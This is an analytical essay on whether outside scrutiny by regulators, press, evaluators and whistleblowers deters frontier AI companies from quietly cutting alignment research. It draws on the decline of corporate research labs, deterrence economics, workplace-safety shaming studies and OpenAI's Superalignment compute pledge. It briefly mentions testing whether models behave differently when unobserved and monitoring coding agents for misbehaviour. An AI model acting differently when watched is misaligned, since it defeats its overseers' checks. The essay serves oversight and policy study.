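# Outside scrutiny of AI companies as a check on cuts to their alignment research

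## How corporate research laboratories shrank, and who noticed

External scrutiny is the observation and judgement of a company by people it does not control, such as regulators, outside evaluators, reporters and academic researchers. The companies that build the most capable AI systems attract a lot of it. Outsiders check, among other things, whether these companies keep funding alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not. This research takes money and scarce staff and does not always help sales, so a company in a hurry may be tempted to cut it back.

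Large companies have cut long-term research before. After the Second World War, AT&T, Xerox, IBM, DuPont and others ran laboratories that rivalled the best universities. From the 1980s on, most of these laboratories shrank, closed or turned towards products. People noticed, sometimes years before the cuts, but they seldom had figures and had no way to make a company change its plans. The common account of this history is therefore about half right. It holds that the cuts drew little public notice, and that AI companies are in a different position because so many people are watching them.

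### Bell Labs

Bell Telephone Laboratories was the research arm of AT&T, which held a near-monopoly on American telephone service until 1984. The National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) lists the transistor, the laser, the solar cell and information theory among the labs' achievements. Telephone customers paid for the work through what MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* calls a "research tax", which AT&T could add to every call and sale. Research was always a small part of the labs, employing about 1,300 of some 24,000 staff, while the rest did development.

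People worried about Bell Labs long before it declined. The US Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1974, and when Physics Today visited in 1976, it found Bell executives considerably concerned about what a break-up might do. The break-up took effect in January 1984. At a seminar that April, recorded by the MIT Research Program on Communications Policy in *Research at Bell* (1984), the moderator opened by saying that many people feared the end of the laboratory. Arno Penzias, the head of research at Bell Labs, answered that it would stay very much as it was and would preserve the depth and breadth of its work. But he confirmed that it was leaving basic economic research, most of which had dealt with the economics of regulation. He also said that discoveries might now appear as patents before anyone published them, and that published reports might become much less technical.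 Either change would let outsiders see less of the research, even if the research itself wasn't cut.

Two House committees and a subcommittee also requested a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress on technical questions. They were concerned, among other things, about how the restructuring of telecommunications was affecting industrial research and development (R&D). In *Information Technology R&D* (1985), OTA judged American work in the field "strong and viable" by most measures, but warned that the traditional measures might be poor guides to future needs. According to its foreword, the study also covered the research organisations that grew out of Bell Labs. Policymakers were therefore already debating industrial research when there was little change yet to see.

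Six years later, in July 1990, Penzias told the assembled research staff that the era of university-style research was over and that their departments would answer more directly to AT&T's business units. Within months, university physics departments learned of the change from the large number of job applications they received from Bell Labs staff. Physics Today published the details for a wider readership in June 1991 in *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991), which drew on several dozen interviews.

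The numbers in that article largely explain why the change was hard to see. The research area still employed about 1,200 scientists, as it had seven years earlier. It still took about a tenth of the Bell Labs budget, which had grown from $1.6 billion in 1981 to about $2.9 billion, well ahead of inflation. A senior vice-president could say that basic research had more money than ever. Within that total, managers planned to shift the balance over about five years from 60% physical sciences and 40% software to the reverse, and physics would lose some 15 to 20% of its budget and staff. It is debatable whether this was a cut at all. To the computing researchers, whose number had risen from no more than 30 to about 150 in twenty years, it looked like growth.

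A young physicist at the laboratory told the magazine that he feared "a kind of gradualism that will be hard to detect", in which the company's needs would come to dictate what people worked on. That is a fair description of internal drift, the gradual shift of a company's research effort from long-term or safety aims towards products, without any announced decision. Penzias had announced a reorganisation, but no announcement could cover the many later choices of research problem that the physicist had in mind.

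By 2001 anyone who read the trade press could see the decline. AT&T had spun off its equipment business, including Bell Labs, as Lucent Technologies in 1996, and Lucent was in serious financial trouble. *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks*, in Physics Today, put the number of researchers at about 600, half as many as in 1999. About 60 people did basic research in the physical sciences, down from about 110 a few years before. In the late 1970s the physical sciences team had numbered 300 to 400. The vice-president of research said Lucent would keep investing 12–13% of its revenues in R&D, though the research part was down a bit. Company policy required a press officer to be present at interviews, and people who spoke with one there described the lab more favorably than those who spoke without one, mostly anonymously.

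In August 2008 the journal *Nature* reported that Bell Labs had given up basic research, and Physics Today's *Bell Labs bottoms out* (2008) repeated this in a one-line notice. Feder (2008) did her own interviews for *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* and found just a few scientists left in fundamental physics, working on two-dimensional electron gases. The company had disbanded its materials science research and a silicon foundry earlier that year. Bell's vice-president of research disputed the *Nature* report and said that about 20% of his staff of 850 did undirected research, a figure nobody outside the company could check. Both accounts can be right, because *Nature*'s claim holds for basic physics but not for all basic research. Physicists still worked at Bell Labs, mostly on optics, networking and wireless.

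Most of Bell Labs' physicists had left by the time Physics Today published *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* (2007). The article reported that around 100 researchers remained in the physical sciences, down from perhaps 400, and that some estimates of the earlier peak were twice as high. Such a wide range suggests that no outsider had been keeping count. Physical sciences research recovered for a while after 1996, during the telecommunications boom, but there is no sign that publicity contributed. Neither the debate of 1984 nor the coverage of 1991, 2001 and 2008 reversed a cut.

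### Xerox PARC and Microsoft Research Silicon Valley

Of the three laboratories, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) is the best example of a decline that drew little public notice. Xerox opened PARC in 1970, and researchers there built the Alto, an early personal computer with a graphical user interface, and developed Ethernet networking and the laser printer. PARC's decline is hard to date because Xerox never shut the centre. The company announced that it was turning PARC into a subsidiary that sought outside clients in 2002, and that it was donating PARC to SRI International, a non-profit research institute, in 2023. The slower change in what people at PARC worked on got less attention, often in articles about other companies. In 2001 Physics Today included Xerox in a list of shrinking industrial laboratories in its article on Lucent, and The Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, mentioned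 PARC in passing while reporting cuts at AT&T Labs, the research group that AT&T had kept for itself.

Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory fits this pattern least well. Microsoft opened it in 2001, and its staff worked on distributed computing, privacy and the theory of algorithms. One of them, Leslie Lamport, received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2014. According to the Computing Research Association (CRA), in *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014), the researchers learned on 18 September 2014 that the laboratory would close the next day, as part of a plan to cut 18,000 jobs across the company. The public learned of the closure almost as soon as the staff did. On 19 September a member of the laboratory published *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab* (2014) on Windows on Theory, a blog he had started there.

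A committee of theoretical computer scientists then organised an open letter to the heads of Microsoft's research arm. IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* reported that the letter was dated 14 October and signed by more than 30 researchers. In a passage reproduced in Computational Complexity's *MSR SVC Letters* (2014), the signatories said they did not see why the closure had to be so sudden and thought Microsoft should have kept people employed until academic posts opened in September 2015. They also asked for a dialogue and for steps to limit the damage, CRA noted.

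Microsoft replied within a week or so. In *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*, Shum thanked the writers, affirmed the company's commitment to fundamental research, and said that no organisation is immune to change, but the laboratory stayed closed. Other departments did more for the people who had lost their jobs. In *Microsoft SVC*, Aaronson described theorists in the Bay Area and elsewhere working together to find them visiting positions. This was generous, but it also meant that universities bore part of the cost of the closure.

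One computer scientist, Welsh (2014), saw no evidence that Microsoft's layoffs were harsher than usual. In *You'll be fine in Silicon Valley*, he counted about 75 researchers affected in an organisation of more than 1,000 scientists and engineers. His count helps explain the letter's weakness, since Microsoft could easily deflect the charge that it had abandoned research by pointing to the many researchers it had kept.

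### What the accounts left out

Stories about famous laboratories cannot settle how far large firms as a group withdrew from research. The best evidence on that comes from Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, who used scientific publications as a measure of research. They took US listed companies that reported R&D spending and held at least one patent between 1980 and 2006, and matched them to 452,297 scientific articles with at least one author on a company's staff. The sample came to 4,608 firms. (The paper's introduction gives 4,068, which looks like a slip: the 2,535 firms that published anything are 55% of the larger number.)

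Average yearly publications per publishing firm fell by about 60% over the period, while patents per firm roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that did little science, so Arora and colleagues also followed the same firms over time and found a decline of about 20% per decade. Among firms already publishing in 1980–85, the decline was about 25%, from some 19 articles a year to 14 ten years later. Articles in the highest-impact journals fell by about a third, while those in the lowest-impact journals held steady. IBM's output doubled from 594 articles in 1981 to 1,212 in 1992, then fell to 602 by 2006 as its patents rose from 853 to 3,626 a year.

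An obvious objection is that firms may have kept up their research and merely stopped telling people about it, much as Penzias had forecast. Arora and colleagues tested this with acquisitions. If science was still valuable and only the publishing had gone out of fashion, buyers should have gone on paying for companies with a scientific record. In the earlier half of their deals the price rose with the target's stock of publications; in the later half the link had all but vanished, while patents kept their value. The authors concede that they cannot rule out a change in publishing habits altogether. Still, the acquisition result is hard to square with secrecy as the main cause, and they read the whole pattern as a fall in what research was worth to the firm that paid for it. (Pressure from investors for quick results is one of several possible reasons they list.)

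Outsiders had to reconstruct this from the affiliations on journal articles because company accounts do not contain it. Under a 1974 standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, a company generally records R&D as an expense in the year it spends the money and discloses the total. It need not divide that total into research and development. If a company that spends $1 billion a year on R&D moves $100 million of it from a physics laboratory to product engineering, it still reports $1 billion, and shareholders cannot see the move in its reports. Lucent could likewise have kept its promise to hold R&D at 12–13% of revenues by spending all the money on development.

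Figures from the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic science, show that the share of basic and applied research in corporate R&D fell from 28% in 1985 to 21% in 2009. As Arora and colleagues point out, these aggregate figures cannot separate changes within existing firms from changes in the mix of firms. They also depend on subjective judgements about where research ends and development begins. The firm-by-firm study appeared twelve years after the last year it covered, far too late to embarrass companies over the decline.

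### Alignment research, and four ways to cut it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their alignment researchers work on training methods that make a model do what people intend, test whether it behaves the same when nothing indicates that it is being watched, and look for ways to read its internal workings. This research draws on the company's safety resources, which are the staff, computing power, money and authority it gives to all its safety work.

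A company can cut such a programme in four ways.

- **Fewer people.** It can lay researchers off, leave posts unfilled, or resort to dispersal, a reorganisation that ends a dedicated team and moves its members or duties into other teams. Microsoft's closure of 2014 was the blunt version.
- **Less computing power.** Experiments on large models need the same chips that product teams want. A group that loses its share can keep every member and get little done.
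- **A narrower mandate.** Staff and chips stay, but the questions change to those that the next product raises. This was the fear at Bell Labs in 1991, and it is the usual form of internal drift.
- **Less authority over releases.** The researchers go on finding problems, and their findings no longer delay or stop a launch.

The old laboratories offer no real parallel for the loss of authority over releases, because basic physicists at Bell Labs never decided whether AT&T shipped a telephone switch. For alignment, losing this authority may matter more than losing staff, since research that cannot affect what a company releases protects nobody in the short run. A staff list does not show this loss, nor does it show a smaller allocation of chips or a narrower set of research questions.

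Outsiders now have several ways to scrutinize AI companies that nobody had for Bell Labs or PARC. Many frontier AI companies publish a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they apply when they find them, and some laws now require one. Government safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models. Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a company with access to some of its internal systems and staff, can see things that are never published. Protected disclosure laws forbid employers from punishing employees for certain reports of wrongdoing or danger. The press also covered the old laboratories, but the closest coverage was in magazines for physicists, whereas general newspapers now report the closure of an AI safety team, sometimes on the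 day it happens.

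## When the prospect of exposure deters a cut

News that one company has closed its safety team deters other companies from cutting theirs only if their executives expect similar coverage and would suffer from it. A company is deterred when it decides against a cut because it expects the harm from exposure to outweigh the savings. Nobody can observe this directly, because a team that survives may never have been in danger. But economists have worked out when a threat of punishment should change behaviour, and several studies of other industries show how companies responded when outsiders began or stopped watching them.

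### The condition for deterrence

The usual starting point is the model of crime in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker meant it to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences. He assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. The expected utility is

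EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction and U the person's utility function. For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − pf, so the offence pays as long as pf is smaller than Y.

A cut to alignment research needs two adjustments. Y becomes B, the amount the cut saves, including the value of the staff and chips that the company can move to products. Conviction then splits into two steps, because no court declares that a company has cut its research. Let p be the chance that outsiders learn of the change, q the chance that they read it as a cut and not as a routine reorganisation, and C the loss that then falls on the people who decided. Exposure deters the cut if

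p × q × C > B

The table works through four cases. All the figures are invented, and B is $100m throughout.

| Case | p | q | C | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility | 0.5 | 0.4 | $300m | $60m | Cut goes ahead |
| Good visibility | 0.9 | 0.8 | $300m | $216m | Exposure deters the cut |
| Good visibility, but the company spends $10m on disguise | 0.9 | 0.2 | $300m | $64m, including the disguise | Cut goes ahead |
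| Good visibility, but investors' approval offsets $250m of the loss | 0.9 | 0.8 | $50m | $36m | Cut goes ahead |

When C is three times B, p × q has to exceed one third. Better detection alone might be just enough. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 while q stays at 0.4 brings the expected loss to $108m. But a margin of $8m would hardly deter an executive who is sure of the saving and unsure of the loss.

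Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014 although the closure was almost certain to become public. Microsoft had kept some researchers elsewhere, which made it less likely that exposure would harm the company, and the visible part of the harm was an open letter.

Deterrence also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose exposure costs shareholders $300m, while the executives who ordered the cut earn bonuses for meeting a launch date. Their own C is much smaller than $300m, and may be close to zero. A chief executive who expects to lose their job over the exposure faces a larger C than one would estimate from the company's accounts.

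Becker concluded that a state facing risk-neutral offenders can catch few of them and fine those few heavily, because catching offenders takes police and courts, while a higher fine costs the state almost nothing. Outsiders who watch AI companies mostly can't do the same, because C depends on how many researchers resign, how many customers leave and what legislators do next, and no outsider can raise it at will. Outsiders can do more about p and q. In Becker's model, that helps most with executives who enjoy risk, because such people respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, while the reverse is true of cautious people.

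### Disguised cuts and welcome cuts

The obvious way to disguise a cut is to disperse the alignment researchers across other teams, because the company can explain that safety is now everybody's job. This disguise is easy to use because some companies that say this will mean it, so outsiders who treated every such reorganisation as a cut would often be wrong.

Let D be the cost of the disguise and q′ the lower chance that outsiders see through it. The company then compares B with the smaller of two amounts, p × q × C and D + p × q′ × C. In the third case of the table, even perfect detection (p = 1) would bring the second amount to only $70m, still below the $100m that the cut saves. Having more reporters ask who has left the team would therefore not deter the cut. Outsiders would need to make the disguise more expensive, or learn enough about the work inside the product groups to tell a real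 transfer from a nominal one.

Approval from investors instead reduces C itself, because C is a net figure. The news that makes researchers resign may also please shareholders who thought the research was a waste. In the example, approval worth more than about $161m removes the deterrent. If it were worth $400m, C would be negative. The company would then do best to announce the cut itself, and extra visibility would make cuts more likely.

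### Safety violations, newspapers and whistleblowers

The strongest evidence that publicity can deter comes from American workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has weak conventional tools for inspecting and fining workplaces. In 2016, it and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules, and the average OSHA inspection in 2009–12 led to about $4,600 in penalties. Multiplying these figures gives an expected fine of less than $50 a year per workplace.

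In 2009 OSHA's regional offices began sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press when the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. OSHA did not announce the cutoffs. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) studies the effect of these press releases using a regression discontinuity design. Workplaces with penalties just below a cutoff were much like workplaces with penalties just above it, so Johnson could compare what happened around each group and attribute the difference to the press releases.

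Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, using inspections over the following three years. A press release about one workplace led to 73% fewer violations at these neighbours. That figure is scaled up because the regional offices followed the rule loosely. In Johnson's draft of the paper (2017), crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points and lowered violations among the neighbours by 0.45 per inspection. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per press release, against an average of 2.36 where penalties had stayed below the cutoff. Before this scaling, the reduction is closer to a fifth.

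The effect weakened with distance, to about 36% within 10 km and 30% within 50 km, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Johnson found no effect in other sectors at any distance. The published estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The draft's estimate was at least 40, but it left out workplaces more than 5 km away and those that OSHA never inspected. Serious accidents fell too. Inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of several workers were 47% less frequent among the neighbours of workplaces above the cutoff. Such accidents are hard to hide, so managers were probably removing hazards, not just concealing them better.

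A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection where unions were strong, but Johnson found no improvement where they were weak. The most likely explanation, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage and unions help them use it.

That part of the finding may carry over to AI companies, which compete for scarce researchers who can leave. The effect on neighbours in the same sector may also carry over, since the few frontier companies watch one another closely. The rest carries over poorly. The law defined a violation, an inspector counted the violations, and a government agency published the result, so q was close to 1 from the start. An AI company can legally move eight alignment researchers to a product team, and nobody issues a citation when it does.

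Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) found that repeating already public safety records in financial reports could change what mining companies did. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include these records. In a conference version of the study, Christensen and colleagues compared these owners' mines with other mines and found that citations and injuries each fell by about 11%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a version covering 151 owners, with the same fall in citations per inspection hour and a 13% fall in injuries.

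These effects are modest compared with Johnson's, but the new rule only put facts that were already public before people who could act on them. The p in the condition should therefore mean the chance that such people notice, which can be low even when the facts are public. The improvement came with a fall in labour productivity, as Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* notes. Mine owners accepted that fall at a time when bad safety news was lowering their market value. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that disclosing an imminent-danger order, which concerns an immediate hazard in a mine, was associated with a 0.39% fall in the owner's value, or $39m for a company worth $10 billion.

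An AI company could report its alignment spending in the same way, and the mine study suggests that this might have some effect even if a diligent outsider could already have worked out the figure. But each company would choose what to count as alignment spending until someone imposed a definition, whereas citations and injuries mean much the same thing at every mine.

Local newspaper closures make it possible to test the opposite case, in which scrutiny of companies weakens. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021) note in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* that US newspaper circulation fell by nearly half over two decades. Their full paper (2022) examined the local facilities of listed companies after a newspaper closed. Violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, and neither the local economy nor the condition of the firms explained the rise. Penalties rose much more than the number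 of violations, so the violations had probably become more serious.

Heese, quoted by Talking Biz News, explains that without local coverage a company can pay the regulator's penalty and keep its reputation. In the condition, p changed little because regulators went on catching violators, but C fell because it no longer included the damage from publicity. The 1.1% figure may be too low, because newspaper stories sometimes prompt inspections, so regulators may miss violations in a town without a paper.

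Still, the number is small, and one reason may be that other observers remained. Journalists interviewed for *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* thought that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies could partly make up for a lost local paper. Many such observers already watch AI companies. Gaining or losing one newspaper probably changes the companies' decisions very little unless that newspaper finds things the others miss.

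Employees can discover such cuts. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* used US government records of whistleblower cases. It found that after an allegation, firms' financial misreporting and tax aggressiveness fell relative to control firms, and the difference lasted for at least two years. *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, by the US watchdog group POGO, says the sample consisted of 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, so it left out whistleblowers who had filed no such complaint.

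The study is weaker evidence that the prospect of exposure deters firms than its title suggests, because all of these firms had already been accused. They may have behaved better because auditors and regulators were now watching them. Some may also have been at their worst when the employee spoke up and would have improved anyway, which a control group can account for only if it contains firms in equally bad shape. Wilde's result is better evidence about whether a company repeats a cut after a scandal than about whether it makes the first one.

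Whistleblowing can be expensive for the company. *Whistle-Blowing*, a study of firms whose employees accused them of financial misdeeds, found that share prices fell by 2.8% relative to the market over the five days around the news, and by 7.3% when the firm was accused of manipulating its earnings. For a company worth $10 billion, 2.8% is $280m, close to the invented C of $300m. But in these cases the investors had been deceived. Shareholders who learn that a company has shrunk its alignment team have no comparable reason to sell, and some may see a reason to buy.

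### When investors are watching

Investors watch earnings most closely, and several studies suggest that this kind of attention harms research. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth, and 55% would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecasts for the quarter.

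Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* reports that finance chiefs admitted changing what their companies actually did, when the researchers had expected to hear about accounting adjustments. Research is convenient to cut because cancelling $10m of it adds $10m to that year's profit before tax, and the damage may take years to appear.

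The executives were answering hypothetical questions, though they had little reason to exaggerate conduct that reflects badly on them. The survey also covered listed companies, whereas a privately held AI company has no quarterly forecast to meet. But it must still raise money, and investors in its next funding round can press for revenue in much the same way.

*The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage* (He and Tian, 2013) reports that firms followed by more analysts produced fewer patents, and that those patents had less impact. Because such firms may differ from others in many ways, the paper also examines firms that lost an analyst for a reason unrelated to the firm. When two brokerages merge and each has an analyst following the same company, the merged business usually dismisses one of them or gives that analyst other companies to follow. Companies that lost an analyst this way went on to produce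 more patents than similar companies, and later patents cited theirs more often, as co-author He explained in an interview with the University of Georgia. The effect was stronger among smaller firms that had few analysts to begin with.

Other studies complicate this result. *Firms' Innovation Strategy under the Shadow of Analyst Coverage* (2019) found that coverage also led firms to acquire more companies and put more venture capital into start-ups. It attributes this to the information that analysts provide, and not only to firms replacing lost in-house research. *Analyst Coverage, Forecasting Bias, and Corporate Innovation* found that coverage in China promoted innovation, as measured by R&D spending relative to sales and by patent citations, although quality fell when analysts' forecasts diverged more. So attention from investors doesn't always reduce research. The effect seems to depend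 on how well analysts understand what the research is worth.

He and Tian's finding is in one way more relevant to alignment than Johnson's, because it concerns research that companies may legally cut. The parallel is still loose, because patents measure inventions a company hopes to profit from, and much alignment research has no such purpose. That probably makes it an easier target for an investor who wants higher earnings. If AI companies had to publish their alignment budgets, the figures would be available both to people who want larger budgets and to people who want smaller ones. If shareholders want smaller budgets, disclosure could lead to the cut it was supposed to prevent.

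### Measured and unmeasured work

Outsiders can cause part of alignment research to shrink even when they all want more of it. A result in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why. In the paper's model, an agent divides limited effort between several tasks for a principal, such as an employer, who can measure only some of them well.

In the simplest case, the agent cares only about total effort, not which task it goes to. If another hour on the first task earns $10 and another hour on the second earns nothing, the agent spends the hour on the first. Raising the reward for the first task to $20 can't help the second, and may take away whatever time the agent would have given it willingly. For example, teachers paid by test scores will spend less time on things the tests leave out. If people will do some work without extra reward, the principal may therefore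 do better with a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even where good output measures exist and employees respond strongly to incentives.

When outsiders scrutinise an AI company, they are in the employer's position and the company is in the agent's. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has 100 alignment researchers. Fifty test new models and publish the results, and the other fifty work on problems that may take years to solve. Outsiders can count the test reports, and they criticise the company if the number falls, but they cannot judge progress on the long-term problems. If the company wants to free 20 people for product work, it will take all 20 from the second group. If critics then demand more testing, it may move another ten from long-term research to testing. It now has 60 testers and 20 long-term researchers, and anyone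 who counts reports will think that its safety work has grown.

Scrutiny can contribute to internal drift. It can also lead a company to cut its alignment programme in ways that outsiders are less likely to notice. A company that expects outsiders to count its alignment staff can keep the staff and take away their computing power. If it also has to publish the computing power, it can narrow the questions the researchers work on, or stop letting their findings delay a launch.

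The argument applies more strongly if the tasks compete with each other. Testing and long-term research draw on the same budget, which is the case Holmstrom and Milgrom's result describes. But testers sometimes find odd behaviour that gives long-term researchers a new problem to work on, and long-term research sometimes produces a better test. Where one kind of work makes the other easier, pressure on the part outsiders can see may support both.

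## What outsiders can measure of alignment staff, computing power and output

A company that wants to cut alignment research quietly will start with whatever outsiders cannot count, which is currently most of it. Frontier AI companies publish no regular figures for their safety resources, so reporters and researchers rely on substitutes. The table lists six of these substitutes and, for each, an easy way for a company to keep the figure steady while cutting the research.

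| Indicator | What it measures | Who publishes it, and how often | How a company can keep it steady during a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | People whose main job is safety | Journalists and independent researchers, irregularly | Count product-safety staff as safety researchers |
| Share of computing power | Chips available for experiments | Companies, if they choose; Anthropic did so for one week of July 2026 | Choose a favourable week or a wide definition of safety |
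| Publications | Finished work that the company released | Companies, continuously; outside counts come about twice a year | Publish work finished before the cut |
| Job advertisements | Plans to hire | Companies, continuously | Leave the posts open and unfilled |
| Grants to outsiders | Money for research elsewhere | Companies, when they make a grant | Pay for a small grant out of a larger internal saving |
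| Accounts of a listed company | Total spending on R&D | Companies, every quarter once listed | Move money around within the R&D total |

### Staff

Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) published the newest count by company in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Olson called her figures a rough estimate, and Mentat objected that they aren't based on any definition of safety work.

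A count of alignment staff depends heavily on who is included. An engineer who trains a filter to stop a chatbot from giving out bomb recipes works on safety, but not on making the model itself pursue what its developers intend. If half of OpenAI's 200 safety staff do work like this engineer's, the company has 100 alignment researchers. It could cut them to 60, hire 40 more filter engineers and still report 200 safety staff.

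The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed companies for its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked for the number of full-time technical staff on each safety research team, told companies to count each person once, and separated immediate product safety from longer-term research. Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, and its "10+" people work on product safety. OpenAI named eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three gave staff numbers. They must know these numbers. They may be keeping them from rivals, or the numbers may be embarrassingly low, but outsiders cannot tell which.

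Departures are easier to count because people often announce them. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Outsiders also need a count of arrivals to tell whether a team has shrunk. A team of 40 that loses 20 people and hires 20 is the same size, though it has probably lost experience.

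### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

Even a perfect staff count would not have shown what went wrong with OpenAI's best-known alignment team. On 5 July 2023 the company introduced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans, to be led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning such systems. ("Compute" means computing power.) The subheading instead gave four years as the deadline for solving the problem and set no period for the 20%.

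Many readers saw a simpler version of the pledge. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", so its wording could cover computing power that OpenAI had yet to buy. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The omission matters when a company's computing power is growing fast, because 20% of what it has today is far less than 20% of what it will have later.

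OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. Within days, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people who knew its work. OpenAI set budgets for computing power each quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra. The team still published some research, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

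One insider told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20% the company had promised. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% in each, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its supply each year after. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 unit-years.

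| Reading of the pledge | Unit-years for alignment | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all computing power, including later purchases | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount in each year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount in each year | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the July 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 20 | 1.3% |

Alignment would get 15 times as much computing power under the most generous reading of OpenAI's promise as under the least generous. Under the last reading, nobody could have shown before the fourth year that OpenAI had broken the promise. The company could also have argued that it had promised the computing power to a problem and not to a team, because it had written that it expected many teams to contribute.

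Still, if OpenAI had meant to spend most of the 20% later, it would have had little reason to disband the team after less than a year, and nothing in Kahn's account suggests such a plan. OpenAI probably broke the promise as most people had understood it. But an outsider could not have proved this without OpenAI's total computing power for July 2023, its quarterly budgets and a list of the projects that counted toward the 20%. Insiders revealed the story more than ten months after the pledge, and they stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company.

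The pledge doesn't seem to have helped the team much inside OpenAI either. Kahn's sources thought the team's computing power had depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said it had been bad from the start. If public knowledge of the pledge had strongly constrained OpenAI, one manager's loss of influence should have mattered less.

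### What a checkable pledge would specify

A pledge that outsiders could check would have to settle the denominator, the period, the eligible work and the auditor in advance.

The share of a company's computing power that goes to alignment is hard to calculate because the total could be the power it has ordered, the power it has running or the power it uses for research. Outside estimates are too coarse to determine these amounts. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 million or 16 million Nvidia H100s, depending on how long chips take to enter service after they are sold. It attributes about 20 to 30% of the total to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI combined. Google and Meta together owned about a third, but their AI laboratories could use much less, because Google also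 rents computing power to cloud customers. A promise of 5% of Google's computing power would therefore be far larger than a promise of 5% of Google DeepMind's.

The period should be short, and the promised share should apply in every period, so that a company can't put off the spending until outsiders have stopped checking. A quarter would suit OpenAI, since it already budgets by quarter.

The work that counts toward the target is the hardest part to define. Companies now use AI models to monitor their own coding agents for misbehaviour, which takes computing power and makes the company safer but isn't research. Testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before its release is closer to research, though the company might have to do that anyway. If both count, a company could meet its target even after stopping its long-term alignment experiments.

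The auditor would need records of which projects used which chips and for how long, and the right to publish the result even if the company misses its target. A complete pledge might be that in every quarter until the end of 2028, at least 10% of the computing power the company uses for R&D will go to projects on a published list of alignment topics, and that an outside auditor will publish the measured share within 60 days. The pledge should define computing power by performance rather than by the number of chips, or the company could keep its promise by using its oldest hardware.

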